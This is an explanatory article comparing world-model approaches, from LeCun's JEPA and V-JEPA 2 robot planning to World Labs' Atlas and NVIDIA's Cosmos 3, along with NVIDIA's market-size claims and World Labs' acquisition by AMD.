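The value of m is just below 1, so the target encoder changes only slightly at each step. Training also doesn't adjust the target encoder directly to make its output easier to predict. This works well in practice, but a constant output would still give a perfect score, so the loss itself doesn't rule out collapse.

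LeCun prefers a newer method, SIGReg, which adds a penalty for representations that carry too little information. It works like this:

1. Encode a batch of images, so that each becomes a point in a space with many dimensions.
2. Pick a direction and record how far along it each point lies.
3. Compare the spread of these values with a bell curve, and adjust the encoder to make the two more alike.
4. Repeat this for many directions.

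If the encoder has collapsed, all the points lie in the same place and the penalty is large. If the spread matches a bell curve of the same width in every direction, the numbers in the representation are independent, so none repeats another. The method doesn't guarantee that the information is useful. LeCun admitted in Zurich that every available measure of information gives only an upper limit, so researchers raise that limit and "cross our fingers" that the true amount rises too.

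### How a robot plans with representations

To give the robot a task, someone shows it a picture of the desired result. The robot encodes this picture as z_goal. It then looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal:

a* = argmin over a₁, …, a_T of ‖P(z_now, a₁, …, a_T) − z_goal‖

This is model-based planning with the distance between representations as the cost. Take a made-up representation with only two numbers, in which the present scene is (1, 2) and the goal is (5, 2):

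| Push | Predicted representation | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | (2.5, 2.1) | 2.6 |
| Medium | (4.6, 2.3) | 0.7 |
| Hard | (6, 9) | 8 |

The robot chooses the medium push. Neither number has to be a length in centimetres, and the engineers may not know what the numbers mean. If the encoder had collapsed to (0, 0), all three pushes would have a distance of zero, and the robot could not use it to choose between them.

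### V-JEPA 2's robot experiments

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested this design on real robot arms. LeCun, who was still at Meta, was a co-author. The team first trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They hid parts of each video and had the model predict the representation of the hidden parts, using the averaged target encoder to prevent collapse.

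These videos don't record any robot's actions, so the team froze the encoder and trained a separate predictor with about 300 million parameters. It learned from less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID, the collection that Guo and colleagues used for Ctrl-World. For each quarter of a second, the predictor received the image, the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and how these three were about to change. It received no information about what task the robot was attempting or whether the attempt succeeded. The encoder couldn't collapse at this stage because it was frozen.

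The team tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID, and collected no new training data there. Each robot had a single low-resolution camera. To choose an action, the model sampled sequences of movements at random, kept those whose predicted results were closest to the goal, sampled new ones near them, and repeated this several times. The robot made the first movement of the resulting plan, then took another image and planned again. Each movement was at most about 13 centimetres.

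In all three tests of reaching a position shown in a picture, the arm got to within four centimetres. The harder tasks, with ten trials each, were grasping an object, moving while holding it, and picking it up and placing it elsewhere. Reed's *Robots Are Learning to Think* gives Meta's success rates for picking and placing as 65% to 80%. Those are good results for unfamiliar laboratories, but ten trials are too few for a precise estimate. A robot that succeeds eight times out of ten could plausibly have a true success rate from about 50% to 94%.

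The robot also had a lot of help with picking and placing, because a person had already divided the task into stages. Besides the final picture, it received one of the object in the gripper and another of the object near its destination. It worked towards the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the final one for four.

Assran and colleagues compared their model with Octo, a vision-language-action model, and with a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video generator that they had trained on DROID. All three could usually reach a position, but their results differed more when the robot had to handle objects. Planning with representations was also much faster than planning with video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports about 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2 and four minutes for pixel-based planning. At those speeds, planning an 18-step task would take nearly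 five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and 72 minutes with video.

This supports LeCun's claim that drawing each possible future is wasteful, but the measured advantage is probably out of date. Assran and colleagues believed theirs was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so nobody had yet optimised it for that. Video models have since become much faster, and some now respond to a driving policy in real time. Even 16 seconds is too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling cup.

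### Results from 2026

Researchers have since made JEPAs smaller and faster. French Tech Journal, which follows AMI Labs closely, describes one called LeWorldModel that has only about 15 million parameters and learns from raw images using two loss terms. It plans 48 times as fast as alternatives built on large pretrained models. LeCun said in Zurich that anyone could train a world model with this method on one graphics chip, but that it had so far handled only simple tasks, mostly in simulation.

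The bigger advance concerned tasks with several stages. LeCun's example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. He can't plan every muscle movement in advance, partly because he doesn't know how long he will wait for a taxi. Instead he plans to get to the airport and catch a plane, then works out how to reach the street, and then how to reach the lift.

Robots have this problem even with a cup. If a robot simply tries to make the scene look more like the final picture, it may never go down to fetch the cup, because that movement can take the gripper away from its position in the picture. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by using two world models that share an encoder. One predicts further ahead and proposes intermediate goals, and the other finds movements to reach them. Success rose on three kinds of task:

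| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing with a real Franka arm | 0% | 70% |
| Long simulated tasks of pushing a T-shaped block | 17% | 61% |
| Finding a way through unfamiliar mazes | 44% | 83% |

The robot arm received only one picture of the goal. Its 70% is close to what V-JEPA 2 achieved when people supplied the intermediate pictures, so the upper level seems to have done much of what those people did. The 0% shows how much the earlier results depended on that help. The two-level planner also needed only a third to a quarter of the computing power.

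In October, a team at AMI Labs extended the idea to three levels. Their H-JEPA raised the success rate on Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze, from 18% to 73%, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). AMI researchers also introduced RoboJEPA, with predictors of up to eight billion parameters that learn from several types of robot. They reported that planning improves predictably with more computing power. If this trend continues, LeCun's approach could benefit from scale as language models have.

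*LeWAM* (2026), also from October, combines the two ways of building an agent that LeCun had contrasted. One model learns both to suggest actions directly and to predict the representations that would result, so it can either act at once or compare its suggestions first. The paper's analyses indicate that the suggested actions guide planning effectively, which makes sense because searching through random movements wastes time on useless ones. LeCun left some room for this approach when he said in Zurich that a familiar action, such as standing up from a chair, could come straight from a policy.

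### Whether a model can safely ignore detail

The main risk in LeCun's approach is that a model may leave out details that are hard to predict but still matter. Suppose a robot is balancing a broom on its palm. A model might reduce its loss by leaving out a barely visible tilt of half a degree, but the robot has to correct that tilt before the broom falls.

AMI Labs' researchers studied this problem in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. According to French Tech Journal, the paper explains why a JEPA that learns only to predict the next step can fail at controlling robots. The remedy is to have the model also learn inverse dynamics, which means working out the robot's action from two representations of the broom. To do that, the model has to keep track of the small changes that the hand causes.

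Randall Balestriero, who has developed JEPA world models with LeCun, believes that without abstraction, AI will remain limited to narrow tasks. But he told 上观新闻's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026) that the biggest problem is knowing whether an abstraction is useful and what it should capture. According to the same article, V-JEPA 2's representations had not been clearly shown to be good enough for planning in open-ended settings. Later results are better, but they still come from tests with tabletop robot arms, blocks and mazes.

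Danijar Hafner, who led the Dreamer 4 project at Google DeepMind, told 上观新闻 that more compression isn't always better. Dreamer 4 predicts in an abstract form, as LeCun recommends, but it learns from pixels. It learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes thousands of actions, so a model trained to reproduce pixels can still support long plans. LeCun's evidence against such training comes mostly from image and video recognition, where he says all the best self-supervised systems (those that learn without human labels) compare representations instead of reconstructing pictures.

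LeCun also says the evidence shows that video generators don't understand the world. Probing studies of those models show that this is too simple. Huang and colleagues, for example, found a good deal of three-dimensional information in them. LeCun's own models have acquired similar information. In Zurich he reported that a small network attached to V-JEPA 2.1 estimated depth from a single image better than one attached to DINOv2. Another V-JEPA model's prediction error rose sharply when a thrown ball vanished in mid-air. Both kinds of training seem to teach a model something about space and physics, but neither yet makes its predictions reliable.

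### Where a JEPA fits in Li's division

A JEPA doesn't fit neatly into any of Li's three categories. It isn't a renderer, because it outputs no pixels. Its predictor alone isn't a planner, because it takes an action as input rather than choosing one.

V-JEPA 2's role is closest to a simulator's, because its predictor serves as the transition rule of a POMDP. But Li wants both people and programs to be able to use a simulator's output. A planning program can compare two of V-JEPA 2's representations, but each one is a set of 360,448 unlabelled numbers, from which an architect can't read the width of a hallway.

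In Zurich, LeCun mentioned a theoretical result that narrows this gap. If a world's underlying variables are independent and follow bell curves, a network trained with his preferred method recovers them "up to a rotation". This means the network's output contains all the information, but each number may mix several variables, such as a cup's position and a door's angle. A program would still have to separate them. The bell-curve condition is also strict, because furniture positions follow a bell curve in few rooms.

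With a search procedure added, the whole system takes an observation and a goal and outputs actions, so it belongs with the model-based systems that Li lists among planners. That is a reasonable place for AMI Labs' robots, but it groups them with vision-language-action models that predict nothing, and the distinction LeCun cares about most is between systems that predict and systems that don't. The Shanghai team's second axis, which is based on how a model represents the world, handles this better because it allows a JEPA to be classed as a simulator that works in abstract numbers.

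### Where Li and LeCun disagree

Li and LeCun both want machines that act in the physical world to have a model of it. LeCun would judge such a model by whether an agent's plans succeed, so he sees no need for it to generate anything visible. Many of Li's users want to see and change what the model produces. A film designer can't use a JEPA that represents where the sofa is but can't show it. LeCun, however, wants to control jet engines and chemical plants and to predict how patients will respond to treatment, and a detailed 3D scene would be little help with much of that.

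Li and LeCun disagree more directly about robots, where Li thinks explicit geometry and physics are central. LeCun said in Zurich that world models "should not be simulators" or digital twins, because useful predictions require leaving things out. He gave the example of engineers designing an aircraft wing, who calculate the air's speed and density in small cubes around the wing and ignore the individual molecules. The example supports abstraction but is a weak argument against simulators, because the engineers' program outputs physical quantities that they can measure and check, which makes it a simulator by Li's definition. LeCun argues more convincingly that nobody can write down manageable equations for everything a robot might touch, so the robot has to learn from experience how some things behave.

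After the talk, an audience member pointed out that engineers like to write constraints in ordinary 3D space and asked how LeCun would tell his system not to bump into a wall. With coordinates, an engineer can require a robot's arm to stay at least 20 centimetres away, but LeCun's system has no explicit geometry in which to write that rule. LeCun answered that he would train a very small network to read each constraint from the representation, using only a few examples. He suggested that two might be enough to tell an open door from a closed one.

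That seems plausible for a door but optimistic for a wall, because the small network would have to be right from every angle and in any light. What the encoder leaves out also matters for safety. LeCun argues that nobody could jailbreak a system (trick it into ignoring its safety rules) if it must satisfy built-in guardrails every time it chooses an action. But the system can obey a guardrail only as well as it can detect a violation. If the encoder has left out a glass door, a rule against hitting doors won't stop the robot from hitting that one. An explicit map can also omit the glass door, but an engineer is more likely to notice the gap before the robot moves.

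Li and LeCun also disagree about what counts as a world model. Li includes video generators, while LeCun said of them in Zurich, "They're not world models." The definition he gave on a podcast is less strict. It would include a video model that responds to actions, such as Ctrl-World, because a robot can use it to predict the consequences of its own actions. Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, also described their version of Cosmos as a "video generation-based world model". LeCun has good reason to exclude a model that only turns captions into clips, but not to exclude every model that outputs pixels.

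LeCun doesn't seem to have replied to Li's essay. He had already criticised generated video in response to OpenAI's Sora, when, according to The Decoder, he called it "wasteful and doomed to failure" to model the world for action by generating pixels. He didn't mention Li in the Zurich talk, but he may have given it before her essay appeared on 3 June, since listings date it to either 1 or 9 June. His colleague Pascale Fung, AMI Labs' chief research and innovation officer, spoke at a machine-learning conference in July. According to Leiphone's *AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, she thinks JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models.

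In an interview before she wrote the essay, reported in TMTPOST's *Fei-Fei Li Lays Out Vision for Spatial Intelligence and Hybrid World Models*, Li defended explicit 3D worlds but said that she and LeCun were "intellectually on the same continuum". She thinks a universal world model will need both implicit and explicit representations. She even said, in support of LeCun's side, that animals "don't do perfect 3D reconstruction" and still navigate extremely well. Her essay's case for simulators would have been stronger if it had explained why robots need more explicit geometry than animals do.

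## The proposed single model that renders, simulates and plans

Li's essay ends by predicting the universal model she mentioned in that interview. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), World Labs' copy of the essay, predicts that her three categories will merge into one foundation model, a large model that developers train broadly and then put to many uses. It would output photorealistic views, physically accurate structure or a sequence of actions, depending on what the user needs. Li expects the categories to merge because she sees them as "projections of a single underlying understanding". For example, she says a single model should be able to render a cup, simulate it and plan how to pick it up.

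Li thinks the three kinds of model have begun to merge. She cites the robot models built on video renderers, as well as Marble, which outputs splats and a collision mesh together. She adds that renderers now respond to actions, users can edit more of what simulators generate, and planners have started to deliberate. The robot models are her best example because pictures and motor commands are very different outputs. Marble's splats and mesh describe the same static scene in two formats, and a renderer that responds to key presses still outputs only pictures.

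### What a "single understanding" could mean

Li's phrase could mean that rendering, simulation and planning draw on the same knowledge, that a model learns them better together, or that one network can do all three. Accepting one of these claims doesn't require accepting the others.

The claim about shared knowledge is the most modest. Researchers can test it by training a model for one job, freezing it, and checking whether a fairly small addition lets it do another. Huang and colleagues found three-dimensional structure in ordinary video generators this way, and Assran and colleagues planned robot movements with an encoder trained only on internet video and images. The jobs clearly share some knowledge, but not all of it, since a renderer doesn't need an object's weight and a robot can lift a mug without using the design printed on it.

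Shared training is a stronger claim. It needs a comparison between one network that learns several jobs and separate networks that learn one each, with the same data and computing budget. There is some evidence for it in geometry. *VGGT ohm* (2026), a paper on networks that reconstruct scenes from images, reports that training on depth, 3D points and tracking together is beneficial, as the original VGGT had shown. The network doesn't need a separate detailed output for each task, because the researchers can base all the training losses on its predictions of depth and camera. For 3D points, the reason is simple. If the camera is at c, a pixel looks in direction r, and the nearest surface in that direction is at distance d, then the surface point is

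X = c + d·r

This is about as close as anyone has come to Li's idea of one understanding producing several outputs. But an action depends on a goal as well as a state. A robot that has to clear the table needs different movements from one that has to leave the cup alone, even when X is the same.

Shared architecture is the easiest claim to demonstrate, since a company only has to build one network with all three outputs. But it proves the least, because the network might handle each job in a separate part. A better test would check whether the outputs agree. For example, a model given a picture of a cup and a planned push might produce a video of the cup sliding 11 centimetres and a state output that puts it 15 centimetres from where it started. Either distance might look reasonable alone, but they can't both follow from one estimate of the friction.

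### Uneven data, and beauty against precision

Li concedes that there is far more video for training renderers than 3D assets for simulators or robot demonstrations for planners. V-JEPA 2, for example, learned from over a million hours of video but less than 62 hours of robot recordings. If engineers mixed the two in proportion, a joint model would get about 16,000 video examples for every robot example. They could repeat the robot data, but a model that trains on the same 62 hours thousands of times may just memorise them. Engineers usually train on video first and on robot recordings afterwards, which produces a copy specialised for robots.

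She also concedes that optimising for visual beauty can sacrifice the precision a robot needs. In joint training, engineers typically add the losses for the different jobs and adjust the shared parameters to reduce the total. Let g₁ be the direction in which the loss for appearance rises fastest, and g₂ the same for the loss for geometry. A small training step of size η changes the loss for appearance by about

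−η(‖g₁‖² + g₁·g₂)

If the two jobs require similar changes, g₁·g₂ is positive and training on geometry also improves the pictures. A training step on both jobs makes the pictures worse if g₁·g₂ is less than −‖g₁‖².

Such a conflict could plausibly arise with a mirror. A realistic picture of one shows a room behind the glass, while a correct collision mesh has a flat surface at the glass. A model that recognises mirrors could produce both. But a network has limited capacity, and if its developers mostly reward realistic images, it may get the reflection right and the surface wrong. Zhao and colleagues ran into a similar problem with robots. Their video models became useful only once training penalised errors that would change the robot's actions. So engineers can reduce the conflict by training explicitly for precision.

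Li calls reconciling these tensions in one architecture "the defining open problem in world model research".

### How Atlas works

World Labs announced its next model, Atlas, on 1 September 2026, three months after the essay. The company trained it from scratch on text, images, video and 3D, and describes it as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". A transformer is the type of network behind language models, in which each piece of the input can influence the others. "Autoregressive" means Atlas generates its output in order, using what is already in its context. As in other diffusion models, each new image starts as noise.

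Rubloff, in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*, identifies the particular method as rectified flow, in which the usual mixture of a real image z₀ and noise ε follows a straight line:

z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε

The network learns to estimate the direction of that line, ε − z₀. Suppose one number in the image is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. Halfway along, the mixture is 0.2 and the direction is −1.2, so subtracting half of that direction gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the original number. A real network only estimates the direction, so generation usually takes a series of smaller steps.

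The context is more unusual because Atlas uses the camera's pose to tie every image to a position in 3D space. The Chinese commentary 动察Beating's *李飞飞的World Labs新发布的世界模型，是真的世界模型吗？* (2026) explains that a pose takes six numbers, which describe where the camera stood and which way it faced. If one photograph of a sofa is taken from the door and another from the window, the poses give the distance and rotation between the two camera positions. Without the poses, the model would have to infer that both photographs show the same sofa.

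Poses also let Atlas's memory work by place instead of by time. In a Hacker News discussion started by johnsutor (2026), the Atlas project lead wrote that the model's context has a limited length, like a language model's, but that poses allow more creative ways of managing it. Half an hour of video at 24 frames a second has 43,200 frames, while World Labs says the context holds over a hundred images. If a system kept only the latest hundred frames, it would have none of the kitchen about four seconds after leaving it. Looking frames up by position, as RTFM already did, lets a system retrieve the few from near the kitchen however old they are, though they may be out of date if something there has moved.

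Users can arrange the context themselves. If they place two unrelated pictures at chosen positions, Atlas will invent a doorway or hallway to join them. A World Labs co-founder who posts as jcjohns said in the Hacker News discussion that the company made its one-minute demonstration video from seven unrelated images and a hand-designed camera path.

### What Atlas outputs

Atlas generates images, 360-degree panoramas and up to a minute of video at 1440p. It also generates depth maps, which give the distance to the surface at each pixel. Combining these with the camera poses produces a point cloud, a set of points with 3D coordinates. Atlas then fills the gaps to make a complete scene of Gaussian splats, according to Rubloff.

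A program can take measurements from these outputs. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cup that is 50 pixels wide and 1.6 metres away has a width of

1.6 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.08 metres

A 5% depth error would make the cup 5%, or four millimetres, too wide or too narrow. That is fine for a film set but might be too much for a robot that has to fit the cup into a holder.

Atlas also invents some of the geometry. It generated an aerial view from one ground-level photograph of a garden, and the garden was accurate but the buildings around it were made up. A second photograph corrected the cottage next door, and a third corrected the main house. Invented buildings may be welcome in a game, but a surveyor can't use them. The co-founder says Atlas can also estimate depth for only the pixels in the photographs and leave everything hidden blank, so in this case, at least, the user can choose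 whether to include invented geometry.

Some people likely to need precision had doubts. In johnsutor's thread, one user wanted 8-by-5-foot walls with paintings of exact sizes and asked whether Atlas would keep the dimensions. A developer of design software complained that world models reconstruct space well but don't produce surfaces that users can edit by typing in a length. Another user noted that a game level needs collisions, which splats don't provide. World Labs released Atlas on 12 November with a tool that converts splats to meshes, which should at least help with collisions. It also offers developer access and integration with Blender, a 3D modelling program.

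On 5 November, a week before the release, the company introduced Frameboy, a version of Atlas that runs in real time. In September the co-founder had described an ideal workflow with a quick, semi-interactive stage for trying out ideas and a slower one for producing the final scene. Frameboy would suit the quick stage.

### Who tested Atlas

At launch, all the published results were World Labs' own measurements. The company had third-party raters compare videos in which the camera follows a set path. Rubloff reports that they chose Atlas over the video model MiniMax H3 75% of the time and over Seedance 2.5 94% of the time. They chose it over Google's Gemini Omni Flash 81% of the time. World Labs ran the competing models itself and published no paper, model card or code with the announcement, so outsiders could not easily check the results.

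The comparison also favours Atlas because it takes the camera's exact position and angle as input, while other models may have to follow a description such as "circle the table slowly". A film-maker who needs a precise shot would care about that difference, though. Raters can judge whether a video looks right and follows the path, but not whether a doorway is 80 centimetres wide, so their votes mostly measure how well Atlas renders.

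World Labs' claim about reconstruction is more relevant to Li's prediction. The company says that Atlas, working from two or three photographs, usually beats the best models trained only for 3D reconstruction. If other laboratories confirm this, it will show that a general model doesn't have to give up precision, but not that learning several tasks together caused the improvement, because Atlas may have had more data or computing power than the specialized models.

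### Whether Atlas renders, simulates and plans

Atlas is plainly a renderer by the essay's definitions. Like Marble, it is also a simulator in the looser sense, because its geometry can be measured. The stricter sense also requires physics, and Atlas provides much less of that.

The part of the announcement called "Space-Time Simulation" covers two uses. In one, three to five phones on tripods or clamps record an event, and Atlas shows it from new angles. In the other, World Labs reconstructs a real place, and Atlas generates the colour and depth images that a simulated robot's cameras would record there. The company reconstructed two large environments for this, each from 24 frames of phone video. Both uses are valuable, but neither requires a system to predict what happens when something is pushed.

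A Hacker News commenter noticed that time always seemed to stand still in the demonstrations while the camera moved. The co-founder replied that Atlas can handle some motion, such as cars in a street and waves, but called this "one area we plan to improve". Another commenter saw dominoes appear and vanish. World Labs has known about this gap since at least October 2025, when it listed worlds that change, and that users can interact with, among the possible extensions of RTFM.

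Generating moving cars also isn't enough to make a model a simulator, since a video of traffic doesn't show what would happen if someone parked a lorry across the road. Atlas handles camera movement better than any other action. In the terms of a POMDP, moving the camera changes the observer's position but not the objects in the scene, so the transition rule is trivial. 动察Beating makes the related point that the published tests concentrate on camera control and reconstruction, and that nobody in the industry has solved the interaction of fluids, cloth and other complex materials. World Labs describes Frameboy as "interactive world exploration", which also sounds like moving a camera, though at a higher speed.

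Atlas doesn't output actions for a robot. The co-founder confirmed this, said its simulations could help train another model as a planner, and placed Atlas "somewhere between renderer and simulator". That seems right, since Atlas covers rendering and roughly half of simulation, although 动察Beating classes it as a simulator, mainly because programs can measure its output.

Atlas also doesn't fit well with Li's argument that appearance can be derived from geometry and physics, because it jointly generates new views from a single photograph and estimates their geometry. The co-founder stressed that World Labs "isn't betting exclusively on explicit 3D", and that many of the results are frames with no explicit 3D representation, although they stay consistent as the camera moves. This supports Li's idea of a common understanding behind pictures and geometry, but gives much less support to the idea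 that geometry has to come first.

### NVIDIA's Cosmos 3

Two days before Li's essay, NVIDIA published models that come closer to her prediction in one respect, because they output actions. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that take in and generate language, images, video, sound and actions. Depending on the input and the request, the same network can answer questions about a scene, generate video, predict the result of an action, infer which action connects two observations, or control a robot.

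NVIDIA illustrates its case for a single model with a home robot that clears the table after dinner. Engineers would now need a vision-language model to find the dishes and make a plan, a second model to move the arm, and a third to predict the results. NVIDIA considers this wasteful, because understanding a scene involves reasoning about what will happen in it, and generating a future requires a good representation of the present.

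| Output | Atlas | Cosmos 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic images and video | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable 3D geometry | Depth, point clouds, splats | Not among its listed outputs |
| Result of a robot's action | Not shown | Yes, as video |
| Actions for a robot | No | Yes |

Each of the two models therefore lacks something the other has. The Shanghai team says Cosmos 3 does all three of Li's jobs, but this counts predicted video as simulation. Cosmos 3 produces actions from pictures without outputting state. If it becomes a reliable basis for robots, that will be evidence against Li's claim that simulators are the necessary bridge.

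Its results are strong for a general model. On NVIDIA's tests, the larger version scored 80.0 for generating video from text, slightly above Google's Veo 3.1 at 79.1. A smaller version scored 39.7 at controlling a robot, against 28.1 for π0.5, the best of the three policies in Guo and colleagues' study. It also scored 25.5 at predicting the results of a robot's actions, against 23.0 for their Ctrl-World.

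The robot scores, however, come from copies that NVIDIA trained further for those jobs. NVIDIA offers one download for generating images from text, another for turning an image into video, and a third, trained further on the DROID recordings, for controlling a robot arm. The three share an architecture, but no single set of parameters provides both the best images and the robot policy. NVIDIA's best results come from specialised versions of a common model, whereas Li predicted one model that switches its output on request.

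Even the general version splits some of the work between separate parts. It uses one encoder for images it has to understand and another for images it has to generate, and each layer of the network has two towers joined by attention. Information can pass between the towers, so the model could still have a single understanding, but calling it one model is poor evidence that it does.

### The case for many specialised models

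Specialised models may persist because they need less computation. A physics engine can simulate a cup falling from a table in 391 steps of simple arithmetic. To show the same fall at 1440p and 24 frames a second, a video model has to generate about nine frames, or 33 million pixels. A unified model could leave out the pixels when a robot doesn't need them, but it would still have to run much of a large network many times a second to correct the robot's grip.

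Customers also want different things. 动察Beating points out that a director cares about camera positions and light, an architect about structure and scale, and a robot developer about having a place to experiment. It concludes that it makes little sense to rank Genie 3, V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos on one benchmark, because they solve different problems.

World Labs' own robot-simulation system provides one of the better arguments for keeping the parts separate. The system, which uses different modelling techniques for different tasks, works with any robot and any policy, so a customer can reuse a simulated task after buying a new arm or replacing the software that controls it. If the simulator and the planner shared parameters, retraining the planner for the new arm could change how the simulated cables behave, and the engineers would have to check both again.

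The record of general-purpose models supports the idea of a single model, since two language models topped Playground's ranking of robot policies. Odyssey, another world-model company, observes in *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)* that the leading laboratories prioritise different capabilities, but it expects these differences to shrink. That could happen without a single model, though, if several companies each sold a similar range of specialised models.

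The most likely outcome for the next few years is probably a compromise like NVIDIA's, in which a company trains one large base model and adapts copies of it. An architect would use a copy tuned to produce accurate walls, and a warehouse operator would use one tuned to control robots' hands. Both would benefit from the shared training Li describes, but the warehouse operator would have little reason to pay for a model that can also render buildings.

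## The trillion-dollar market claim and the money behind it

Li's case for simulators is partly commercial. In the World Labs essay, she calls their "commercial surface area" enormous and gives one figure in support. She writes that NVIDIA estimates its Omniverse platform alone has "more than a trillion dollars of addressable market", all of it in industrial uses such as factories and supply chains. TMTPost put this figure in a headline. Li cites no source for it, and in the most detailed breakdown of NVIDIA's trillion-dollar figure, Omniverse accounts for much less.

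### Where the trillion comes from

NVIDIA presented a trillion-dollar estimate to investors in spring 2022, at the event recorded in GuruFocus' *NVIDIA Corp Investor Day Transcript* (2022). The estimate was for the company's whole business. techovedas' *What are 5 verticals of Nvidia $1 Trillion Opportunity*, which credits the numbers to NVIDIA, divides the trillion into five long-term yearly markets:

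| Market | Size per year |
|---|---|
| Data-centre systems for cloud and internet companies | $300 billion |
| Self-driving vehicles and robots | $300 billion |
| Omniverse for industry | $150 billion |
| AI software and cloud services for businesses | $150 billion |
| Gaming | $100 billion |

Omniverse makes up 15% of the total. Adding self-driving vehicles and robots, which arguably belong with it because they train in simulation, brings the sum to only $450 billion.

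Three years later, NVIDIA still used the figure for the whole company. A fact sheet from NVIDIA (2025) lists a "$1 trillion available market opportunity" among the company's key statistics, next to yearly revenue of $130.5 billion.

Li may have had a different statement in mind, because NVIDIA has published several large market figures. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia believes physical AI systems are a $50 trillion market opportunity*, the company sees a $50 trillion opportunity in factories, transport and humanoid robots, and a trillion-dollar potential in cars alone. In its annual chief executive's letter, NVIDIA (2025) describes Omniverse under a heading about transforming "$100 Trillion of Industry". That is close to the world economy's yearly output, so it can only mean the size of the industries that might use the software rather than what they might pay for it. The most likely explanation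 for Li's sentence may be that somebody applied the company's trillion-dollar figure to one of its products.

NVIDIA doesn't seem to have published the full calculation behind the $150 billion. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed how he thought about Omniverse on an earnings call in late 2021, which CRN's *Nvidia CEO* reports. He imagined 100 million cars, each with something like an "Omniverse Avatar", an AI assistant, for which somebody would pay $1,000 a year:

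100,000,000 × $1,000 = $100 billion a year

Both inputs are round-number guesses about the future, and halving the price would halve the result. Also, an assistant that talks to drivers is not a simulator in Li's sense. Huang also mentioned opportunities in shops and warehouses, which are closer to what Li describes.

Some financial analysts were unsure what Omniverse was. WePC quotes Stacy Rasgon of the brokerage Bernstein, who joked that his team felt "a little too 'boomer'" to understand it. He said they were starting to get an inkling of what might be possible, and recommended the shares.

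### From addressable market to revenue

An addressable market is the amount that all sellers together could take in, usually per year, if every customer who might use a kind of product bought it. To get from there to one company's revenue takes two more numbers:

revenue = addressable market × fraction that customers actually spend × company's share of that spending

If the addressable market is $1 trillion a year, customers eventually spend a fifth of that, and one company wins 5% of the spending, its annual revenue would be $10 billion, or 1% of the addressable market. With a $150 billion market, the same assumptions give $1.5 billion.

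The size of a market doesn't make a company more likely to win 1% of it than 0.01%, which would be $100 million out of a trillion. Business plans often treat 1% as a cautious guess because it's a small number. A company could estimate its revenue better by counting the factories that might buy its software and asking what they pay now for the same job.

NVIDIA doesn't appear to publish Omniverse's revenue separately, but an older figure gives a rough upper limit. In its *Investor Presentation Q3 FY24* (2023), NVIDIA expected revenue from all its recurring software, support and services to reach an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of that financial year. Huang had guessed that about half of Omniverse's sales would be hardware and half licences. Even if the entire $1 billion had come from Omniverse, an equal amount of hardware sales would have brought the total to only $2 billion, a little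 over 1% of the $150 billion. The true amount was presumably much lower, though it may have grown a lot since 2023.

Huge estimates sometimes come close to being right, as with another part of NVIDIA's trillion-dollar estimate. NVIDIA's *NVDA Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports data-centre revenue of $62 billion for a single quarter, up 75% on the year before. Four quarters like that would total $248 billion, not far from the $300 billion that must have looked extravagant for data-centre systems in 2022, though the categories may not match exactly. The Omniverse estimate could also come true, but NVIDIA's success in data centres is weak evidence for it, because those customers are mostly buying chips to train and run AI models.

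NVIDIA's Omniverse does have industrial customers. The company reports that Caterpillar is using Omniverse to build digital twins of its factories and supply chains, for jobs such as predicting when machines will need maintenance. Belden uses a system that combines Omniverse with other software to monitor dangerous areas and inspect products in factories and warehouses.

These examples also show that a large market for Omniverse isn't necessarily a large market for World Labs. Caterpillar needs a model of its own factory that is kept up to date with data from its machines. Marble can generate a convincing factory from a photograph, but it can't predict when a particular press will break down. Li's wider list of fields that depend on simulation includes drug discovery, but researchers there simulate molecules, and a generator of rooms and streets is no use for that.

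### What investors have paid

World Labs attracted a lot of money before it had much to sell. It raised $230 million in autumn 2024, according to Feedbagel's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li Launches World Labs to Advance Spatial Intelligence Technology*. World Labs (2026) announced another $1 billion on 18 February 2026, bringing the total for the two rounds to $1.23 billion. Investors in the second round included AMD, NVIDIA, the design-software company Autodesk, Emerson Collective, Fidelity and Sea.

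Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which launched in March 2026, has also raised over $1 billion. The two companies are pursuing different designs. Both could succeed in different industries, but the funding doesn't show which approach is better for robots.

World Labs has not disclosed any revenue, so its investors were paying for what they expected the company to become. That is normal for a research-heavy start-up, but it means the amount they invested isn't evidence that customers want simulators.

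### The sale to AMD

World Labs (2026) announced on 28 September 2026 that it had agreed to join AMD. AMD valued the all-stock deal at about $8.2 billion. *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B* (Lilly, 2026) calls it the second-largest acquisition in AMD's history.

On Monday 16 November, seven weeks after the agreement, AMD announced that it had completed its acquisition of World Labs (EconoTimes, *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team*, 2026). Li is now AMD's chief scientist. She and her co-founders Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall still lead the World Labs team, which is continuing its research on foundation models.

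The $8.2 billion price is less certain than a cash price would be. AMD's shares fell by 10.88% on 30 October and by another 7.52% on 2 November, to $466.84, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). Shares worth $8.2 billion before those two trading days were worth about $6.8 billion after them. If the contract fixed the number of shares, World Labs' owners bore the loss, but if it fixed their total value, AMD had to issue more shares. Telecompaper's *AMD completes World Labs takeover* still gave the price as around $8.2 billion when the deal closed.

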